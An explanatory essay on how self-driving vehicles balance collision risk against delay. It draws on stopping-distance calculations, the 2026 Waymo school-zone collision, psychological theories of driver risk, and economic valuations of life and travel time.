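# Safety and Progress in Autonomous Driving: How Acceptable Risk and Delay Might Be Specified

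## What do safety and progress mean for a self-driving vehicle, and when do they conflict?

A self-driving vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate and brake, with no person at the controls. Waymo runs such vehicles as robotaxis in several American cities. Passengers want to reach their destinations (progress), and everyone on or near the road wants the vehicle to avoid hitting people (safety). These goals often conflict because the vehicle could nearly always lower its chance of a collision a little further by driving more slowly or waiting longer. Someone therefore has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Engineers can do this explicitly, by writing down a number, or implicitly, by adjusting the software until the ride seems about right.

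### The basic terms

The software has two main jobs. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings: what is there, where it is and how fast it is moving. Driving policy uses that description to choose what the vehicle does next. The planner, which is the software that carries out the driving policy, compares possible trajectories many times a second and picks one. A trajectory is a path with a speed at every point along it. "Slow to 20 km/h beside the van" and "hold 30 km/h and move half a metre to the left" are two trajectories for the same stretch of street.

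Collision risk is the probability of a collision per hour, kilometre or trip, weighted by severity where the difference between a scratch and a death matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) puts a human driver's chance of causing an injury accident at 2 in 100,000 per hour of driving, or one accident in about 50,000 hours, which engineers call the mean time between failures. Hourly risk can make slow driving look safer than it is. A vehicle travelling at half the speed takes twice as long to complete a trip, so its hourly risk can halve while its risk per trip stays the same. Risk per trip or per kilometre is therefore a better measure for comparing speeds.

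Progress is movement along the route towards the destination. Delay is the extra travel time for passengers or other road users compared with a stated baseline. Delay means little without that baseline, because a cautious car that is slow compared with an impatient commuter is still fast compared with a bicycle.

### Perception errors and policy choices

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its safety method on a difference between perception and driving policy, which is deciding what the vehicle should do. Perception has a ground truth. Two people would agree on whether there is a car ahead, so an engineer can count how often the system gets it wrong. Reducing those errors makes the vehicle both safer and better. Driving policy has no ground truth because it depends on what happens next, which the vehicle's own actions partly determine. In Mobileye's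 example, a vehicle meets another car at an intersection, and one person thinks it safer to yield while another thinks it safer to take the right of way and keep traffic moving. People often judge such decisions only after an accident, when they know the outcome.

On Mobileye's account, a safer driving policy is not always a better one. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, a pedestrian might run out, so the safest vehicle would drive slowly enough to brake even for a child who rides into the road on a fast electric bike. It would also block the street, and no human drives like that. Mobileye concludes that society balances safety against efficiency by fixing a "reasonable risk", that speed limits already define part of it, and that regulators should formally define the rest. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, the company's leaders, Shalev-Shwartz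 and Shashua (2024), ask for a failure rate at least as good as the human one. They also ask for the elimination of unreasonable risk, because drunk and careless drivers make the human average worse.

The claim about driving policy seems right, but the claim about perception needs a qualification from Mobileye's own earlier work. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper behind the company's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, distinguishes misses, where the system overlooks a real object, from ghosts, where it reports an object that doesn't exist. Reducing both involves no trade-off. But with a given detector, an engineer can usually reduce misses by letting the system report objects on weaker evidence, which produces more ghosts and therefore more needless braking. Perception therefore also involves a choice between risk and delay, which someone makes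 when setting the threshold for reporting an object.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) makes that choice explicit. Its algorithm calculates a lower bound on the risk that a suspected perception failure creates, and flags the failure only when the bound exceeds a threshold γ between 0 and 1. A flag can then trigger a safety manoeuvre. The algorithm uses a threshold because reacting to improbable dangers may hurt the vehicle's performance. The mathematics doesn't determine γ, and the paper suggests different values for motorways, city streets and passenger pick-ups.

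The two jobs also interact, because a slower driving policy can make some perception errors harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out that a perception error causes a collision only in a critical driving situation, and the frequency of such situations depends on speed range, road type and traffic density. Using data from German highways, the paper derives a required perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ for a mean of a million hours between collisions. The requirement would differ on another kind of road or at other speeds.

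Better perception won't resolve the policy question, however. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates vehicles that meet hazards at intersections, with policy failure rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ once perception has correctly detected a hazard in time. In this model, the safety of the whole system depends mainly on the policy failure rate, and the other parameters barely matter, because perception seldom fails and the remaining risk comes from how the vehicle responds to hazards it has detected. This result follows from the chosen parameters, so it is a reason to take policy seriously but not a measurement of real traffic.

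### The street with parked cars, in numbers

Suppose the planner must always be able to stop before reaching a pedestrian who steps out from between the parked cars. Let *s* be the sight distance, meaning how far ahead the pedestrian first comes into view. Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *t* the time before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration. The vehicle covers *v·t* before it starts to slow and *v²/(2a)* while slowing, so it can stop in time if

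v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ s.

With *t* = 0.5 s and *a* = 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, each assumption about sight distance determines a top speed and the time needed to drive a 200 m street at that speed.

| Assumed sight distance | Highest speed | Time for 200 m | Delay against the 10 m case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 24 s | – |
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 38 s | 14 s |
| 2 m | 10 km/h | 73 s | 49 s |
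| 1 m | 6 km/h | 126 s | 102 s |

Halving the assumed sight distance from 10 m to 5 m adds about 14 seconds. The same cautious vehicle is about 23 seconds slower than a driver who takes the street at 50 km/h, so the delay depends on the baseline. The delay rises steeply as the assumed sight distance shrinks, and in the last row the vehicle moves at walking pace.

The 14-second delay can prevent a collision. If the planner assumes 10 m and a child appears at 5 m, the vehicle travels 4.2 m before the brakes take effect and hits the child at about 28 km/h, having barely slowed. A planner that assumes 5 m stops in time. The Drive's *Intel wants to use math to prove self driving cars are safe* reports that Intel, Mobileye's parent company, proposed this kind of rule for passing parked cars, with the speed calculated from an assumption about how pedestrians move. Someone still has to choose that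 assumption, because the formula only converts it into a speed.

An engineer could try to choose between the speeds by working out how much delay to accept for a given reduction in collision risk. At the human average of 2 injury accidents per 100,000 hours, a 24-second passage carries a risk of roughly 1 in 7.5 million. If the slower speed removed all of that risk, preventing one injury accident would mean delaying 7.5 million passages by 14 seconds each, or about 29,000 hours in total. On a street a hundred times as dangerous as average, the figure would be about 290 hours. The result depends heavily on the risk of this street at this time of day, which an engineer will rarely know well.

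A Waymo vehicle struck a 9-year-old girl on a street much like this one in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, records that she was crossing midblock near an elementary school. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, she had got out of a queued car and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the boundary of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

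Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) defends the vehicle's response. The system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. This is evidence about perception and braking, but it leaves open whether 17 mph was the right speed to begin with. The federal vehicle-safety regulator's concern is closer to that question. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" so near a school at drop-off time. On the assumptions used above, a car at 17 mph needs 8.6 m to stop. To stop within 5 m, it would have to travel at about 12 mph, which would add about 11 seconds over 200 m.

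A speed of 17 mph may count as careful by the standard of local drivers. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, University of San Francisco researcher Riggs says that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. But 17 mph is far too fast if the standard is a vehicle that can stop for any child at any distance.

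### Everyday driving and the trolley problem

Public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly concerned the trolley problem, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must "choose" whom to hit. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that mundane situations, such as a crosswalk with a poor view or a left turn across oncoming traffic, deserve more attention. These situations involve a trade-off between safety and mobility, and they come up on practically every trip.

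He gives two reasons why such situations are hard for a machine but easy for us. One is that a machine needs specific instructions. A person understands "slow down" without a definition, but a programmer has to specify how much the car should slow, which depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. Copying human drivers is a poor solution, since studies find that they yield differently according to a pedestrian's age, race and income. Pedestrians may also learn to exploit a car that always gives way.

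The other reason is scale. How one reasonable person drives makes no significant difference overall, but a software rule applies to every vehicle that runs it, at every crosswalk. If a fleet makes 100,000 passages a day down streets like the one above, the 5 m assumption delays its passengers by a total of nearly 400 hours daily, and the 10 m assumption exposes 100,000 passages to whatever risk it leaves. In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, Himmelreich describes this effect of scale as "Algorithms become policy". He also accepts that no car moving faster than walking pace can avoid a child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is "way too slow".

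Himmelreich rejects the argument that trolley cases are too rare to matter, because rare events still happen in the long run. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* reports a supporting calculation that, with 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year, one trolley case per 12 billion miles would still mean about 1,000 a year. Himmelreich objects to trolley cases for different reasons. First, a car with enough control to select its victim will often have enough control to avoid the crash. Second, trolley cases assume that outcomes are certain, while the parked-cars street involves only probabilities. Third, they call for one person's moral verdict where people reasonably disagree and need a political settlement. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he calls trade-offs about risk the bigger and more general problem.

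### One manoeuvre, the route, the fleet's permitted roads

So far the choice has been how fast to drive during a single manoeuvre. A planner makes many other choices on this scale, such as how large a gap to wait for before turning left, how much room to leave a cyclist, and whether to creep forward for a better view.

A vehicle can also trade progress for safety through its choice of route. At drop-off time it could take a longer route to avoid the school street, and its speed setting for passing parked cars would then not matter there. Whether the detour lowers the risk of the trip depends on the roads it uses. Two extra kilometres with several busy junctions may carry more risk than 200 metres driven slowly along the school street.

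The decision about which roads the fleet may use sits above both. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways after repeated incursions into construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* notes that losing the freeways could significantly change the routes, length and cost of rides. A trip that moves to surface streets avoids freeway construction crews but passes more crosswalks and parked cars. A regulator who looks only at freeway incidents will miss this added exposure, and even a planner that weighs each manoeuvre perfectly doesn't control which roads are open to the fleet.

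### When slowing down adds risk

Slowing down is not always safer, even within one manoeuvre. Himmelreich asks about the car close behind. Suppose both cars travel at 30 km/h and brake equally hard, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. That driver covers 12.5 m before braking, so if the gap is any smaller, an emergency stop by the car in front ends in a rear-end collision. The stop is very probably still right if there is a child in the road, but if the vehicle brakes for something that isn't there, it creates both a danger and a delay. A stationary vehicle can also be a hazard, as when robotaxis stalled and blocked San Francisco streets during a power outage in December 2025.

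Some changes improve both safety and progress. Moving away from the parked cars, where the lane is wide enough, lets the sensors see further between them. Faster detection also helps. If it cuts the time before the brakes take effect from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, a vehicle can still stop within 5 m at 24 km/h instead of 19, and it recovers more than half of the 14 seconds. Safety and progress start to conflict once engineers have no more improvements of this kind to make and can adjust only the vehicle's speed.

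## Why do ordinary road users accept delay without weighing safety?

Human drivers face the same conflict between safety and progress, but they rarely notice it. Someone who waits 40 seconds at a red light, or crawls behind a bus for two stops, gives up time and probably gains some safety without weighing one against the other. Some writers on road safety nevertheless describe drivers as trading one for the other. *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds*, an appendix to a book from the US National Academies, starts from the premise that drivers have to trade safety against travel time in everyday travel. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) similarly says that people get into a car at all because they believe the benefit of travelling outweighs the danger.

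Drivers certainly trade safety against progress, but it is much less clear whether they weigh the two in their heads. This matters to an engineer who hopes to find how much delay people accept for a given reduction in collision risk and to program that exchange rate into a vehicle.

### Rules, queues and very small probabilities

The law requires drivers to wait at a red light, so few ask whether stopping for 40 seconds at an empty junction at two in the morning is worthwhile. Those who do are probably thinking about cameras rather than safety. The wait also lets other drivers through, and the roles may reverse at the next junction. Convention can lead drivers to accept delay even without a law. Everyone queuing behind a stopped bus loses the same half-minute, nobody loses their place, and the bus will soon move off.

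Drivers would struggle to estimate the risk anyway. RAND puts American road deaths at about one per 100 million miles, which would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year 10,000 years to cover. Injuries are more common, but at the average human rate given earlier, a person who drives for an hour a day would have an injury accident about once every 137 years. That driver can see the delay on the dashboard clock on every trip, but would almost certainly never find out if a change of habit halved their accident rate.

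The engineers who design junctions do not seem to weigh safety against delay on drivers' behalf, since they usually measure a junction's performance by delay. The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference on how much traffic a road can carry, grades junctions from A to F by control delay, which is the average number of seconds that a signal or stop sign adds to each vehicle's trip, including time spent slowing down and queueing.

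| Grade | Delay at a traffic signal (seconds per vehicle) | Delay at a stop sign (seconds per vehicle) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 10 | up to 10 |
| B | 10–20 | 10–15 |
| C | 20–35 | 15–25 |
| D | 35–55 | 25–35 |
| E | 55–80 | 35–50 |
| F | over 80 | over 50 |

The grade does not take crashes into account. Two signals with an average delay of 30 seconds both get a C, even if one has ten times as many injury crashes. The limits for each grade are based on how much delay drivers will tolerate. People tolerate a longer wait at a signal, where they can relax until the light changes, than at a stop sign, where they have to keep watching for a gap. Traffic engineers deal with safety separately, for instance when they set the length of the yellow light, and a different manual, the Highway Safety Manual, covers crash prediction. An engineer can therefore look up how many seconds of delay are acceptable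 at a junction, but that figure is not tied to any reduction in risk.

### What drivers respond to instead of risk

The Finnish psychologists Näätänen and Summala proposed in 1974 that drivers normally feel no risk. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, they write that drivers satisfy their motives, chiefly the wish to arrive, in such a way that they feel no risk of an accident. "Zero" refers to this feeling, and the real danger may be considerable. With experience, driving becomes a habit and the threshold for fear shifts, so drivers keep margins that are too short and make objectively dangerous manoeuvres. The theory therefore applies both to a driver who waits calmly behind a bus and to one who calmly overtakes it just before a bend.

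Summala later extended this into a theory of multiple comfort zones. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012), a doctoral thesis that reviews and tests the main theories, describes drivers as keeping safety margins around the vehicle, which they judge mostly by the time left before they would hit something or cross the edge of the lane. Drivers also want adequate progress, and they have preferences about obeying rules, comfort and enjoyment. While all of these stay within a tolerable range, the driver feels mildly comfortable and carries on. When a margin gets too short or progress stalls, the driver feels discomfort and acts. Behind the bus, the margins are ample and progress is poor but tolerable. At the fourth stop, the slow progress may no longer be tolerable, and the driver starts looking for a way past.

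In Fuller's theory, drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving within a preferred range, mostly by changing speed. Difficulty depends on how the demands of the road compare with the driver's capability, which varies with skill, tiredness and so on. If the demands exceed the capability, the driver loses control. Rain increases the demands and fatigue reduces the capability, so both should make drivers slow down. In a later version of the theory, drivers judge difficulty by a feeling of risk that is always present, but the actual probability of an accident still has no role.

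Wilde claimed the opposite. His 1976 theory of risk homeostasis holds that drivers keep their accident risk at a target level, which they set by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of caution. If engineers widened a road, drivers would speed up until the risk returned to that level. If he were right, makers of self-driving vehicles could measure the target and adopt it. But Lewis-Evans notes that people are barely aware of a probability as small as that of an accident, so they can hardly monitor the slight changes that a safety measure produces. Several reviewers also consider the theory circular or impossible to falsify. Fuller's theory has a milder form of that problem, because anyone can explain a driver's failure to react to a change by supposing that the preferred range was wide enough to include it.

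### Does the feeling of risk rise steadily with speed?

If drivers are guided by a feeling of risk that is always present, the feeling should grow as they go faster, so that they can tell where they are on the scale. Fuller, McHugh and Pender tested this in 2008 by showing people videos of three roads at speeds that rose in steps of 5 mph. The feeling of risk rose with speed in almost a straight line (r² = 0.98), as did the ratings of difficulty, although the researchers had expected the feeling of risk to stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. Showing the speeds in rising order may have contributed, since it can lead viewers to score each clip slightly higher than the last, but Fuller later said that other orders had produced the same result.

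Lewis-Evans repeated the test in a driving simulator with 47 students and put the speeds in random order. With the speedometer covered, the students drove a residential street at nine fixed speeds from 20 to 100 km/h and a dual carriageway at nine from 80 to 160 km/h. After each drive they rated their feeling of risk from 1 (none) to 7. The ratings stayed flat, between 1 and 2, up to about 50 km/h on the street and 110 km/h on the dual carriageway, and rose at higher speeds. On the street, speed explained none of the variation in felt risk between 20 and 40 km/h, but 51% between 50 and 90 km/h.

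The students also drove each road once at a speed they chose, averaging 58 km/h on one and 117 km/h on the other. Lewis-Evans arranged the ratings around each driver's chosen speed and found that it was generally just below the speed at which difficulty and felt risk began to climb. The ratings followed the same pattern in a second experiment, in which people followed another car at different distances.

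Another of his experiments is even harder to reconcile with the idea that drivers keep risk or difficulty at a target level. Drivers tried to hold a speed lower than they preferred while doing a demanding mental task. Their ratings of risk and difficulty went up, but they drove faster. If they had been keeping either one at a target level, they should have slowed down. Instead, they seem to have drifted back towards a habitual speed once they stopped paying attention to how fast they were going.

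These results support thresholds, with some reservations. The drivers in the first experiment were young, the simulated roads were empty, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator. A seven-point scale may also miss small changes at low speeds. Still, even when asked about risk on a questionnaire, many of the students reported none at the speed they had chosen.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Lewis-Evans describes Summala's driver as someone who decides in this way. The difference from optimising is easy to write down. An optimiser picks the action *x* with the smallest value of

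T(x) + λ·R(x),

where *T* is travel time, *R* is the probability of a collision and *λ* is the exchange rate, in hours per collision avoided. A satisficer takes the first action that meets a set of conditions, such as

time to collision ≥ m and delay ≤ d.

The second rule contains no exchange rate between delay and safety. As long as the margin exceeds *m*, the driver won't accept even a second of delay to lengthen it. If the margin would fall below *m*, the driver accepts any delay up to *d* to restore it. Estimating *λ* from this behaviour would give zero in the first case and a very large number in the second.

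When a driver can't meet both conditions, for example because traffic is so dense that every gap is too short, the driver has to relax one of the limits. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke found that hurried drivers consistently accepted shorter time gaps and cornered harder. They infer that drivers have a comfort-zone boundary, which they cross only with some extra motive, such as being late, and a dread-zone boundary further out, which they don't cross voluntarily even when they are in a hurry.

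Traffic engineers usually assume a single critical gap, the shortest that a typical driver would accept. In the Highway Capacity Manual, the base values for a two-lane main road are 4.1 seconds for turning left off it and 7.1 seconds for turning left onto it from a side road. Engineers adjust these for factors such as gradient and heavy vehicles, but not for how long the driver has waited. If a long wait affects drivers as hurry does, a driver who rejected a six-second gap on arrival might accept a five-second one after a minute. Bärgman and colleagues varied hurry, not waiting time. The two effects could differ in size, because a driver who has waited has also had longer to study the traffic.

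If waiting does lead people to accept smaller gaps, delay can itself create risk. A robotaxi that waits for a very large gap keeps its own safety margin, but it delays the drivers behind it and makes them more impatient, and some of them may then pull into gaps they would otherwise have rejected.

### The minutes that drivers think they save

Drivers make systematic errors in judging the time side of the trade-off, even though they can see their travel time. They underestimate the time they save by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate it when speeding up from a high one, which psychologists call the time-saving bias. Most of the early evidence came from questionnaires, but Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, tested it in a simulator.

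Twelve experienced drivers each drove two trips of about 17 minutes, one of 8.5 km at 30 km/h and the other of 28.3 km at 100 km/h. They then drove each distance again at the speed they thought would save exactly three minutes.

| | Starting from 30 km/h | Starting from 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed needed to save 3 minutes | 36.4 km/h | 121.5 km/h |
| Average speed driven | 45.5 km/h | 113.5 km/h |
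| Time saved | 6.14 min | 2.21 min |
| Time the drivers thought they had saved | 3.56 min | 3.25 min |

When drivers sped up from 30 km/h, they saved twice as much time as they intended, but when they sped up from 100 km/h, they saved much less than they intended. In both cases they believed they had saved roughly the intended amount. They judged their average speed accurately, so the mistake lies in how they converted speed into time.

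Increasing speed from *v₁* to *v₂* over a distance *D* saves D·(v₂ − v₁)/(v₁·v₂) in travel time. Svenson found in 1970 that people's estimates are closer to (v₂ − v₁)/v₂, scaled by the distance as they perceive it. Over 10 km, going from 30 to 40 km/h saves 5 minutes, while going from 70 to 110 km/h saves about 3. The intuitive formula gives 0.25 for the first change and 0.36 for the second, which reverses the order. When Svenson asked people to choose between two road schemes with these speeds, they preferred the second.

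The bias affects how people drive, or at least how they say they would. In *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, Peer gave drivers a hypothetical trip on which they were running late, and those with a stronger bias said they would need to drive much faster to arrive on time. Experience reduces the bias only a little. In *Professionally biased*, Peer and Solomon (2012) questioned taxi drivers and ordinary motorists during real journeys through slow city traffic. Both groups misjudged the time saved, though the taxi drivers overestimated it less.

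Drivers also misjudge safety. In *Different heuristics and same bias*, Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2018) describe a known error in which people overestimate how well they can brake after speeding up. On a fast road, both errors make going faster seem more worthwhile than it is, because drivers overestimate the time saved and underestimate the extra stopping distance.

Hurrying in city traffic may not save any time. *A study on young male drivers' performance and cognitive shifts* asked drivers to save time on real roads around a campus. They sped and changed lanes more often, which shortened the trip on stretches without traffic lights but made little difference on stretches with them. Their driving became riskier, but their anxiety did not rise significantly. Zero-risk theory would predict this result, which suggests that drivers can't rely on feeling calm to tell whether they are driving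 safely.

### An exchange rate that no driver holds

Tarko, a traffic engineer, has nevertheless built a model on the assumption that drivers trade safety for time. In the model, drivers prefer the speed that minimizes the weighted sum of perceived crash risk, the value of the time spent and the perceived risk of a speeding ticket. He used the observed speeds of cars and trucks on four-lane rural and suburban roads in Indiana to infer the weights that would produce them. The main features that drivers treated as signs of risk were frequent junctions, buildings along the road and sidewalks.

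A simpler version, without the ticket, shows how a speed can imply an exchange rate. Let *r* be the risk of a death per kilometre at speed *v*, and suppose that it grows with the *n*th power of speed. Driving 1 km/h faster then saves about 1/v² hours per kilometre and adds about n·r/v deaths. If *v* is the driver's preferred speed, these two must balance, so

λ = 1/(n·r·v) hours per death.

At the American average of one death per 100 million miles, a speed of 100 km/h and *n* = 4 (a common rule of thumb for fatal crashes), driving slightly faster saves about 400,000 hours, or 46 years, of travel time per additional death. For the driver, one extra km/h over a 100 km trip saves 36 seconds and adds a 1 in 40 million chance of a death. Drivers don't feel a difference that small, but their choice of speed still implies a trade-off between time and the risk of death. Economists make the same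 inference when they estimate the value of a life from speed limits.

The same reasoning weakens Wilde's theory, because even drivers who did make the calculation wouldn't usually hold their risk constant. *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* treats drivers as maximisers of utility, as Wilde did, and shows that risk returns to its old level after a safety improvement only under very restrictive conditions. More generally, drivers offset a considerable part of the improvement by changing how they drive. In the simple version above, if new barriers halve the risk at every speed, the preferred speed rises by about 15% and the risk per kilometre falls by 13% instead of 50%.

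Tarko's model probably doesn't show that drivers weigh safety against delay, because a satisficing driver, who only wants to stay comfortable, could drive at the same speeds. Sidewalks and junctions make the task harder and the margins shorter, so that driver would slow down there too. One of Tarko's findings fits a convention better than a calculation. The speed limit seemed to make fast drivers slow down and slow drivers speed up. The prospect of a ticket explains the first effect, but it gives slow drivers no reason to go faster. They may be taking the limit as a sign of how fast people are supposed to go.

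Tarko doesn't claim that drivers are fully rational, and his model remains useful for predicting speeds. But the exchange rate it produces reflects a mix of mistaken beliefs about time and braking, fear of the police, and local custom. It describes what drivers do on those roads and shouldn't be treated as what they think a life is worth or what they would want from a robotaxi.

### Slowing down to find out

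A careful driver on the street with parked cars slows beside a van even though nobody is in sight. A margin based on time to collision can't explain this, because nothing is in the car's path yet. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström and Wei (2023) propose that drivers slow down partly to get information. Engström works at Waymo, and such models are partly meant to simulate human drivers for testing automated ones.

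Their model uses active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience. The simulated driver compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts:

G = −(expected preference for the outcomes) − (expected information gain).

The first part favours actions that lead to outcomes the driver wants, such as moving along without hitting anyone. The second favours actions that reduce the driver's uncertainty. Passing the van slowly, or further out, scores well on the second part because the driver will see what is behind it in time to react. Once the driver can see that the space is empty, there is little left to learn, and the first part favours speeding up again.

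The paper applies the model to drivers passing an object that blocks their view, and to drivers who divide their gaze between the road and another task. In both cases, the single principle was enough to produce human-like behaviour, without a separate rule for each situation. This doesn't show that people's brains work this way, because a threshold on perceived difficulty might also slow a driver passing a van that blocks the view.

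In this model too, somebody has to specify how strongly the simulated driver prefers avoiding a collision to arriving sooner. Those preferences set the exchange rate, which is how much delay the driver will accept for a given reduction in risk. The model also gives a reason for the delay to be temporary, because the driver slows only until the uncertainty is gone.

### What an engineer can copy

An engineer can copy much of the structure of human driving. A planner doesn't need an exchange rate between safety and delay to stop at a red light. It can also keep margins measured in seconds, as Summala's drivers do, treat slow progress as one condition among several, and slow down where its view is blocked.

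The sizes of human safety margins are harder to copy into an autonomous vehicle. A person's margin develops over uneventful trips, and if Summala and Näätänen are right, it becomes too short because those trips were uneventful. A planner that learned its gaps from recorded traffic would also learn the gaps of late and impatient drivers. Surveys on how autonomous vehicles should distribute risk avoid that problem, but they collect opinions that people may never have followed when driving. When no option satisfies every condition, a person can take the five-second gap without stating a rule, but an engineer has to specify in advance which condition to relax and by how much.

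Ordinary drivers' best excuse for not weighing safety against delay is that the risk is too small for them to see, but a company that runs a fleet doesn't have that excuse. By RAND's arithmetic, 10,000 vehicles driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in six weeks, enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Injuries and near misses would accumulate much faster. With that much data, the company can estimate how many collisions its vehicles would avoid by waiting for a longer gap in traffic at a given kind of junction, and how many hours its passengers would spend waiting.

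## Can collision risk and travel time be priced in money?

A company that runs a fleet needs a common unit to compare the collisions avoided with the hours spent waiting. Governments have had the same problem for decades, because widening a road or lowering a speed limit changes both travel times and deaths. They usually convert both into money, and some engineers have proposed scoring a self-driving vehicle's choices in money too.

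### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing in advance whose. The figure does not measure what a particular person would pay to escape certain death, which might be everything they own.

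The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated March 2026).

Economists often infer the money value of a risk of death from wages. If workers in one job run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more than similar workers in a safer job, they seem to accept $10 million per expected death. Other researchers ask people what they would pay for a safer commute, for example. The results differ widely. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) cites a review by Viscusi and Aldy of 49 studies, with a mean estimate of about $7 million and a standard deviation of $5.6 million.

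The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012. Officials have since adjusted the figure only for inflation and real income growth, so its 56% rise does not reflect new evidence about how people value risk.

### The price of an hour

Saving an hour of travel is worth something because the traveller can work or enjoy the hour instead, and sitting in traffic may be unpleasant. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) values an hour of business travel at what the employer pays for an hour of the employee's time, including benefits and payroll taxes. For personal trips, researchers estimate the value of time from choices in which people can pay to save it, such as between a toll road and a free one, and express that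 value as a share of hourly income.

These estimates vary too. Van Benthem cites one estimate of 93% of the average wage, from an affluent area, and another of 54%, which Wolff inferred from how petrol prices affect driving speeds. Van Benthem applied the Department's shares as 50% for local personal trips and 70% for personal trips between cities.

A comparison by Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists the federal values of travel time for 2026 grant applications. In 2024 dollars, an hour is worth $21.80 for local personal travel, $28.20 for personal travel between cities and $37.20 for business travel. Time spent waiting counts double.

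The Department accepts that saved time is worth less to travellers who can work on the way, as a robotaxi passenger can by answering email. The $21.80 figure may therefore be too high for time spent riding in a robotaxi and too low for time spent waiting for one on the kerb.

The matching value of a statistical life for 2024 is $13.7 million. Dividing it by $21.80 an hour gives an exchange rate of about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of travel per statistical life. At the business rate, the result is 368,000 hours, or 42 years. The simple model of drivers' speed choices in the previous section gave about 400,000 hours, which is surprisingly close given that drivers don't make this calculation.

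### What American states accepted in 1987

A legislature that raises a speed limit accepts extra deaths in return for shorter journeys, usually without putting a price on either. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) inferred the price from one such decision. The federal government had held every state to 55 mph since 1974, originally to save fuel. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates, and forty did so at once.

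The two economists had usable speed data for 21 of those states, which they compared with seven that stayed at 55 mph. They also looked at urban interstates and other main rural roads in the same states, where the limit couldn't rise. Anything else that changed across a whole state, such as a bad winter, should have affected those roads too.

People slow down on roads that are already dangerous, so simply comparing speeds with deaths would have been misleading. In their data, that comparison shows almost no relationship. They therefore used only the variation in speed that came from the new limit, a technique economists call instrumental variables.

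Average speed rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, but the death rate rose by roughly 35%. The states saved about 125,000 hours of travel, or 14 years, for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. This is an upper bound on the value of a statistical life in those states, because a state that valued a life at more than the time it stood to gain would have kept the old limit.

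The official exchange rate is about five times the rate implied by the trade that forty states accepted, so a planner using the official rate would have rejected that trade. Either the official rate overstates what people will give up for safety, or the states made a bad trade.

In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) defend the view that the states understood the consequences of raising their speed limits. They note that a widely circulated 1984 report had summarised the effect of speed limits on deaths, and that no state went back to 55 mph. Neither point is very strong. A legislature can keep a popular limit without checking the calculations, and van Benthem notes that official documents hardly mentioned non-fatal accidents or pollution. The count of extra deaths may also be too high for a state as a whole. If the faster interstates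 drew drivers away from more dangerous rural roads, some of the extra deaths on the interstates replaced deaths elsewhere.

The companion paper also gives a reason to doubt the official figure. Its separate estimates of the value for each state range from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Only three of the 21 underlying estimates were statistically significant, and chance could explain the differences between states. All 21 average $1.14 million, but those three average $2.31 million. If journals prefer significant results, the published literature will overstate the value, and the paper suggests that this bias extends well beyond studies of speed limits. Data like these are also a weak basis for setting a separate exchange rate for each city.

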